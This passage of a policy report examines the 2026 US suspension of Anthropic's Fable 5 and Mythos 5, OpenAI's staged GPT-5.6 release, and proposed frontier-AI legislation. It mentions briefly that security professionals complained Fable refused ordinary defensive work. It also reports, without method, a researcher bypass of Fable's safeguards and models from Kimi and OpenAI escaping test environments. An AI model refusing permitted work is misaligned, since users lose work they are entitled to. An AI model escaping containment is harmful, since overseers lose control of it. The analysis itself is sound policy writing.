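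The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The report convinced officials that users could soon unlock dangerous abilities, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

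Anthropic replied the same evening that the bypass was minor and that rival models already on sale could do the same things without a bypass. It added that no developer can yet make a model impossible to bypass, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supports a government power to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said that the directive met none of these conditions.

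The company then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable, and that every model tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but CyberScoop also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not new.

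The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that joint work on the risks had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day.

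To get there, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended existing work, so it is hard to tell which ones the government insisted on.

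CAISI had little influence on any of this. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that the decision resulted from a struggle between people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Weakness in the model's safeguards had led to the shutdown, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both those safeguards and the new ones and consider them extraordinarily strong.

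### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

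On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of its most powerful model, which it said was at the government's request. Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and the officials responded with their views. OpenAI said the model had not reached the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a full release but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

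CAISI had a larger role this time. It tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to the public, and the company did so two days later. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

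That was legally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. Politico had reported, according to Bove, that Anthropic refused requests to take Fable down voluntarily. OpenAI could see what happened after that. Officials were also inconsistent in how they spoke about approval. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and a person familiar with his conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6.

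| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Method | Export controls | Request |
| Who could still use the model | Nobody at first, then over 100 organisations with Mythos | About 20 partners at first |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days from preview to full release |
| Security concern | A way round Fable's safeguards | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |

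### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not released the document or said how it would test models or when testing would start.

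In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had shown the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller developers and those that publish their models openly. CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

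There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the government's model reviews secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers. But this does not justify hiding how long a review takes, who decides or how a company can challenge the decision. Even China's regulator publishes its pass marks and a list of the services that have completed their filings.

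Companies that have seen the framework can plan their releases around it, while smaller rivals have to guess. This has the same effect as entry-barrier capture. It would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test only if large developers had sought the secrecy, and the coalition's complaint does not depend on showing that they did.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the Commerce Department acted. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

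After talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. They also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these measures and calls the record the government produced to justify them "slim".

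The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

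In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

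The Pentagon's supporters, such as Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, reasonably object to a supplier of essential military software keeping control over lawful uses of it. A general cannot plan around a tool that its maker might restrict. But this is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, not to make contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence. The breadth of that requirement is the best evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic as well as protect itself.

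The dispute was about what the Pentagon would buy, not whether a model was safe to release, so neither ruling establishes why the Commerce Department acted in June. But the dispute shows that the same administration was willing to use a national-security power broadly against a company that had refused its demands.

### Justified caution or overcaution

Officials had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards prevent the public from using those abilities. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a way past most of the safeguards at once. An official reading Amazon's report could reasonably have worried more about future bypasses than about the one it described.

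If a criminal had used Fable to attack a bank that weekend, people would have asked why officials had ignored a written warning. Before the report arrived, an attack would have been Anthropic's fault, but afterwards officials would have shared the blame. Friedman expected fear of such blame to make regulators refuse good products.

A rough calculation shows why a short pause is easier to defend than a long one. Suppose that losing Fable cost its users $50 million a day and that a serious attack would cost $20 billion. A two-day pause would cost $100 million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack by at least half a percentage point. An 18-day shutdown would cost $900 million and would have to lower the chance by at least 4.5 points. If attackers could get the same help from other models, shutting down Fable would hardly lower the chance at all. Checking this should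 have taken a few days, especially as Anthropic had pointed out this possibility on the first evening.

The terms on which Fable returned make the long shutdown harder to justify. The new filter deals with the method in Amazon's report, but nobody claims that it prevents the broader bypass that officials had more reason to fear. If that danger was serious enough to justify taking the model away from everyone, it still was on 1 July. Judging by what officials have made public, the shutdown was a wrongful refusal because it lasted too long and covered too many people. They may have had classified evidence that would change this judgement.

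The restriction on GPT-5.6 was more reasonable. The model was new, its hacking ability was close to that of Mythos, and some customers could use it in a preview while CAISI ran its tests. OpenAI released it a couple of weeks after the preview, as it had hoped.

Two short delays are too few to show overcaution. Eighteen days is only 4% to 6% of the 10 to 15 months that a model stays current. The new filter harms security professionals a little every day, which is easier to overlook because the official record shows only that the model is back on sale. They had already complained that Fable refused ordinary defensive work, and the filter makes it refuse more.

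The people who lost access to the model in June knew what they were missing, unlike Friedman's patients. Anthropic, which said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, could identify the decision that ended their access and challenge it publicly within hours. That probably helps explain why the controls lasted 18 days rather than several months.

### Whether Anthropic's standing mattered

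A third possible failure is selective enforcement. The test is whether a company on better terms with the government would have received the same treatment for the same model.

In June, the government restricted models with similar abilities from OpenAI and Anthropic, which allows a rough comparison. It made a request to OpenAI, with time to prepare and a list of customers who could start at once. It gave Anthropic an order on a Friday evening, effective immediately, with hardly any explanation. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February, and the White House had removed CAISI's director in April partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

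But the comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic's models were already on sale, so a quiet delay was no longer possible. Officials had a specific report of a bypass in Fable but no similar report about GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been discussing its release with the government since before the Fable shutdown, while Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw its model when officials asked. And if the administration had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have had no reason to restrict OpenAI two weeks later or to let Fable return so soon.

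Officials were most likely alarmed about hacking in general and treated Anthropic more harshly because relations were already bad. The case for deliberate retaliation is much stronger for the Pentagon's designation, which a judge has ruled was retaliation, than for the export controls.

The Cato Institute sees as much danger in the system as in any one decision. It calls the system a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies that decline the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. In its view, this is in some ways worse than an FDA for AI, which it also opposes. The FDA has to follow a procedure set by Congress and decide on technical grounds, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and outsiders don't know why Fable was judged too dangerous on 12 June but safe enough on 30 June.

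People with quite different politics have made similar criticisms. Roytburg and Nolan report in Fortune that Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a post quoted by CyberScoop. He contrasted the ban on Fable with the same bureau's willingness to let companies sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

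A formal procedure would not remove favouritism, as the FDA's priority vouchers show, but it would make it easier to prove. If a company could read the standard, it could show a court that a rival with a similar model had passed. Cato wants Congress to write such a procedure. Proposals already before Congress include the FRONTIER Act, which contains emergency powers over dangerous models, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill.

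An informal system can also influence companies without punishing them. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models. A company in that position has a reason to avoid criticising officials, whatever those officials think of its safeguards.

### Long inattention and sudden alarm

The government's behaviour before and after June looks more like laxity than overcaution. It dropped mandatory reporting in 2025, and the president postponed and then softened his order after technology executives complained. Developers can still release a model without telling anyone. The office with the most expertise has a tiny budget and no authority, and the official tests cover only one kind of danger.

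Industry influence explains part of this. Executives reportedly asked the president for changes, and the signed order cut officials' access from the draft's 90 days to 30. But Trump also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China and had opposed AI regulation from the start, so he may have needed little persuading. Thirty days may also be enough for a good test, and the shorter period matters less than the fact that developers can choose whether to participate.

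Fable's launch shows how little the voluntary system achieved. The government helped test the safeguards before release and allowed the launch. Three days after the launch, it decided that the model was too dangerous for any foreigner to use. Either the tests missed something that officials considered decisive, or the officials who ordered the shutdown ignored them. A body that tested models thoroughly before release, and whose findings guided officials' decisions, would have had less need for an emergency order.

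Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expects the pattern to continue. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, and that interest in strengthening CAISI could then rise suddenly because "some scary thing happens" or people get hurt. Congress would then risk designing a regulator in the weeks after a disaster, when officials and politicians are most afraid of blame.

Export controls also have limited reach. In July tests, CAISI and the British institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In August, according to Khanna's letter, the model escaped from a test environment onto the internet. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so Washington cannot withdraw it the way it withdrew Fable.

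## The US bills on frontier AI and the companies' influence on them

Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed laws that would replace the improvised controls of June 2026 with a set procedure. The main bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, developers would not need permission to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous one.

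### Who has to do what

The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each tier in the table adds duties to those of the tier above it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
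| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization to assess its safety measures |

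A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier, so a developer that had spent $20 billion but earned only $3 billion would stay out of the top tier, no matter how capable its models were.

Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from a regulator that keeps widening the law's coverage. But developers are learning to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could then bring it under the law.

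Most fines are up to $1 million a day for each violation. That could be more than a fifth of the revenue of a company that had just entered the top tier, but less than 1% for a company earning $50 billion a year.

### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The verification organization judges whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must consider the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass.

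Counting benefits protects against overcaution because the assessor has to consider what users would lose without the model. But a very useful model could pass without a cheap safeguard. If spending another $1 billion would halve the risk in this example, the safeguard would save $5 billion on average, yet the model would pass without it. The developer will also know most about the likely benefits and has a strong incentive to overstate them.

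The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A hundred separate cyberattacks costing $50 million each would cause $5 billion in damage without meeting this definition.

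Failing the test has few direct consequences. The bill would fine a developer for failing to hire a verification organization, withholding information from it or not answering its report, but it sets no explicit penalty for inadequate safeguards.

### Assessors whom developers hire

A verification organization would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. To get one, it would have to explain its methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could then see a developer's internal records, and would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate.

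None of this would have to happen before a release. A developer could launch a new model between two reports, as long as it published its own risk assessment. If the verification organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but it could not itself stop the model.

The developer would choose the organization that assessed it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an annotated critique of a proposal by OpenAI, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five, so an assessor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its possible market. The same problem arose with Boeing's representatives, who depended on Boeing for their jobs, and with state bank supervisors, who depended on fees from banks.

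The risk of losing their licences gives assessors some reason to resist their clients. The under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to fail the test, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This could make assessors too cautious, because they could protect their licences by listing every conceivable fault.

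But people harmed by a model could rarely sue the assessor. They could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since one catastrophe could cost far more than any assessor was worth. But with this much protection, an assessor would bear very little of the harm from a wrongful approval, while a dissatisfied client could immediately take its business elsewhere.

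### Competition among assessors

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argued that private bodies could pay more than the government for scarce experts and revise their standards faster. If the government revoked a body's licence, the developers it had certified would lose their legal protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

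Like Ball's plan, FRONTIER would use licensed private assessors, but it would require very large developers to take part and would protect the assessor from lawsuits instead of the developer. A developer would therefore lose less by choosing a weak assessor than under Ball's plan.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports a criticism of Anthropic's draft bill by Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI. Bullock expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". Licensing makes this less likely, but only if officials are willing to revoke licences. With only two or three auditors in the market, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an auditor.

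An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

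The bill would let officials order another assessment to check the first one's findings, similar to the rechecking in Gujarat, but it would not assign assessors or pay them centrally. Rechecking is also harder for AI, because inspectors can measure the smoke from a chimney but have no comparable instrument for the risk of a catastrophe.

Khan suggests that the government could assess the models itself. Private assessors make sense when there are too many products for officials to handle, but officials could handle five developers. Government assessors would not depend on developers for fees, and they could more easily use classified information about weapons. But CAISI's small budget and rapid turnover of directors show how hard it could be to build such a team.

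### Orders of 45 and 90 days

The commerce secretary could suspend the release, development or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition includes any "present" catastrophic risk, so it could cover a foreseeable risk long before a disaster is close. A cautious secretary could read this broadly, while one who favoured the industry could wait until harm was almost certain.

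The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

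A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the latest facts. If the secretary did not renew it, the order would expire and the model could return.

These deadlines still leave room for serious mistakes. Together the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days, or 30% to 44% of the 10 to 15 months it stays current. Courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The secretary, or an officer the secretary picked, would also run the hearing, so the official who issued the order would in effect judge it.

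The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable lasted 18 days, so under FRONTIER it could have begun and ended without an ordinary court review. But the secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for ending it, and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic's argument that rival models could do the same things might not have been enough, because the bill exempts information that people can find elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

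FRONTIER would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using any other power, such as export controls, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still restrict a model by citing a lesser security concern, or privately ask a company to wait. The bill makes unauthorised restrictions unenforceable, but that would do little against a request like the one to OpenAI, which was never legally enforceable.

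The president can fire the secretary at will, and the secretary would appoint the under secretary. A written finding would make selective enforcement easier to expose, but the president could still influence the decision.

### Replacing state laws

The bill grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft covered much more than dangerous models, including workforce training and AI literacy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

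The sponsors then narrowed the range of state laws the bill would override and strengthened its auditing rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing, called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. These changes count against a simple account of capture, because they moved the bill toward what its safety-minded critics wanted.

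The July bill would still stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause targets. States could continue to protect children and regulate how people use AI.

The override would start as soon as the bill became law, and it has no end date. Yet large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework, and very large ones would have up to a year after the first verification organization received a licence. Because California's law is already in force, the country could for a time have weaker rules than before. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal.

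A single national rule also has advantages. A model released in California is available in every other state, and OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access. The sponsors could keep these advantages and avoid the gap in coverage by leaving each state law in place until the corresponding federal duty began.

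### OpenAI's deadline for CAISI

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, before FRONTIER was introduced. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response.

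Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation, though the plan doesn't specify its length. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The 1938 drug law worked similarly, although the FDA could at least refuse a drug within its 60-day limit.

Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and proposes a limited extension instead. The requirement would be weakest when several companies launched models at once and CAISI was busiest. A company would also gain from slowing its evaluation, for example by supplying records late, unless the clock stopped while CAISI waited for them.

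The deadline has a reasonable purpose, since without one a small office with no formal veto could still delay every frontier model by falling behind. OpenAI would also postpone the requirement until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. But the lack of a veto matters more than the deadline, because a developer could release a model even after CAISI had finished its work and found a serious danger.

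OpenAI wants developers to remain legally responsible for severe harms. That liability would discourage reckless releases, but a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed the company's assets.

### Anthropic's June and October proposals

On 10 June, Anthropic proposed something much closer to an approval body. Khan describes it as a regime modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos.

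By October the company was circulating a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on the 16th. Like FRONTIER, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators would not need licences and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. A judge who kept closely to the listed harms would be biased toward wrongful approval.

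A president can influence a commerce secretary more easily than a judge, which is a good argument for involving a court. Anthropic had reason to worry about such influence after its dispute with the Pentagon. But a judge would have to settle a technical dispute quickly, and the developer would probably know more about it than anyone else involved. FRONTIER prioritizes speed by letting the secretary act before a court can review the decision.

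| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | OpenAI's June plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Licensed organizations that developers hire | Evaluators that certify themselves | CAISI before release, plus outside auditors |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court | Nobody under the plan |
| If officials do nothing | The model goes on sale | The model goes on sale | The model goes on sale after the deadline |
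| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |

Hashim argues that Anthropic's business interests prevailed over its safety concerns, and that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under current law. But he thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

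Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

Anthropic's change of position is consistent with both self-interest and a sincere fear of political abuse. The draft's court requirement addresses that fear, but allowing unlicensed evaluators does not, because the government could license evaluators without gaining any power to punish a particular developer. The evaluator provision is therefore better evidence that the company was seeking lighter rules.

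### Lobbying, elections and jobs

OpenAI reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $2 million in 2024. Anthropic also spent about $3 million, more than four times its 2024 total. Meta spent about $26 million, though much of that concerned its social networks.

These totals show that companies care more about what Washington does, but not what their spending achieved. The totals combine spending on AI safety with spending on other subjects, such as copyright, data centres and government contracts, and leave out most advertising and grants to think tanks. Higher spending can lead to lenient proposals, but a company may also spend more in response to strict ones because it is losing.

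Companies and their investors spend far more on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers want to block state AI laws and prefer a federal framework, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The committee's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

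In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the wider Public First effort, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that has pressed the White House to screen models. Anthropic therefore helped fund people who wanted stricter rules, and months later its draft bill disappointed many of them.

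Election spending can influence politicians even if it never changes a result, because a legislator may avoid a bill to keep a wealthy committee out of the next race. That makes the spending's effect hard to measure. Comparing winners and losers is also unreliable, because committees often back candidates who would have won anyway.

The industry has lost some important votes despite its money. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Republicans dropped another attempt to block such laws, this time through the annual defence bill.

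People also move between the companies and the government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI under its earlier name, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he became President Trump's science adviser. Khan thinks these moves are almost unavoidable because few people outside the companies know how to test these models. She recommends rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

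Job histories show who had access to whom, and perhaps who shared the industry's outlook, but not whether anyone did favours. Researchers cannot repeat the patent study here, because American AI officials have made only a handful of comparable decisions.

### What researchers have found about capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

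Interviews like these can uncover influence that lobbying records miss, including what Sunstein calls epistemic capture. But the figures measure how many experts raised a subject, not how often the influence occurred or whether it changed a policy. The experts may also have drawn on the same well-known stories.

In 2026, Abeba Birhane and her co-authors used a sample of 100 news articles to study industry influence. Articles can document particular meetings, statements and changes of policy, so other researchers can check the evidence. But journalists write about conflict and famous companies more than routine meetings, and several articles may describe the same event. Researchers therefore cannot use a count of articles to estimate what share of AI policy the industry has captured.

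A study of public comments followed in November 2026. Comments record what each company asked for before officials decided, so researchers can compare the requests with the final text. A match is weak evidence of influence, since officials may have already wanted the same thing. Companies can also make their most important requests in private. Executives reportedly got the June order on AI security postponed through phone calls, which would not appear in public comments.

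The methods work better together, since none of them alone is enough for Carpenter and Moss's test of capture. The softening of the June order comes fairly close to meeting that test, although the president already disliked regulation. Anthropic's draft shows what one company wanted, but Congress has not adopted it, so it is evidence of attempted influence rather than capture.

FRONTIER would override state laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted, and would rely on private assessors. But it would also let officials suspend a model without going to court first. OpenAI's plan would not let them suspend a model, and Anthropic's draft would require them to go to court first. FRONTIER puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers, so it does not look like an attempt to keep out small competitors. Khan notes that audits could still impose an entry cost on a company just reaching the frontier.

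### Pressure for stricter rules

The companies' disagreements limit their influence. When OpenAI's president and Anthropic finance opposing political groups, legislators can find industry support for more than one position. Peltzman's theory predicts a compromise in this situation. Influence is more likely to matter where the large developers agree, and the clearest example is their wish to replace state laws.

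State laws have helped the supporters of federal regulation too. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than several, so members of Congress can demand safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws. If Congress overrode those laws without getting much in return, the companies would have less reason to accept a stronger federal law later.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. This is evidence against the idea that politicians are lax because voters want them to be. But people who support safety in a survey may not know what a verification organization is, let alone vote against a politician who weakened one, while the companies will follow such details closely.

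The summer's incidents gave politicians a more specific danger to fear. In the week the FRONTIER Act appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, as saying such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, called the situation a "four-alarm fire".

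The escape probably had little effect on the bill's contents, because the sponsors had published their first draft in early June and were almost finished. It may have affected what people expected from Congress afterwards more. Hashim argues that AI safety mattered much less politically when the sponsors wrote FRONTIER than it did by October, after more incidents and public warnings from AI company employees. He thinks this made October a particularly bad time to propose a weaker bill.

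Alarm over frontier AI has not yet led Congress to pass a law. The House referred FRONTIER to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Later that month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass FRONTIER before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.
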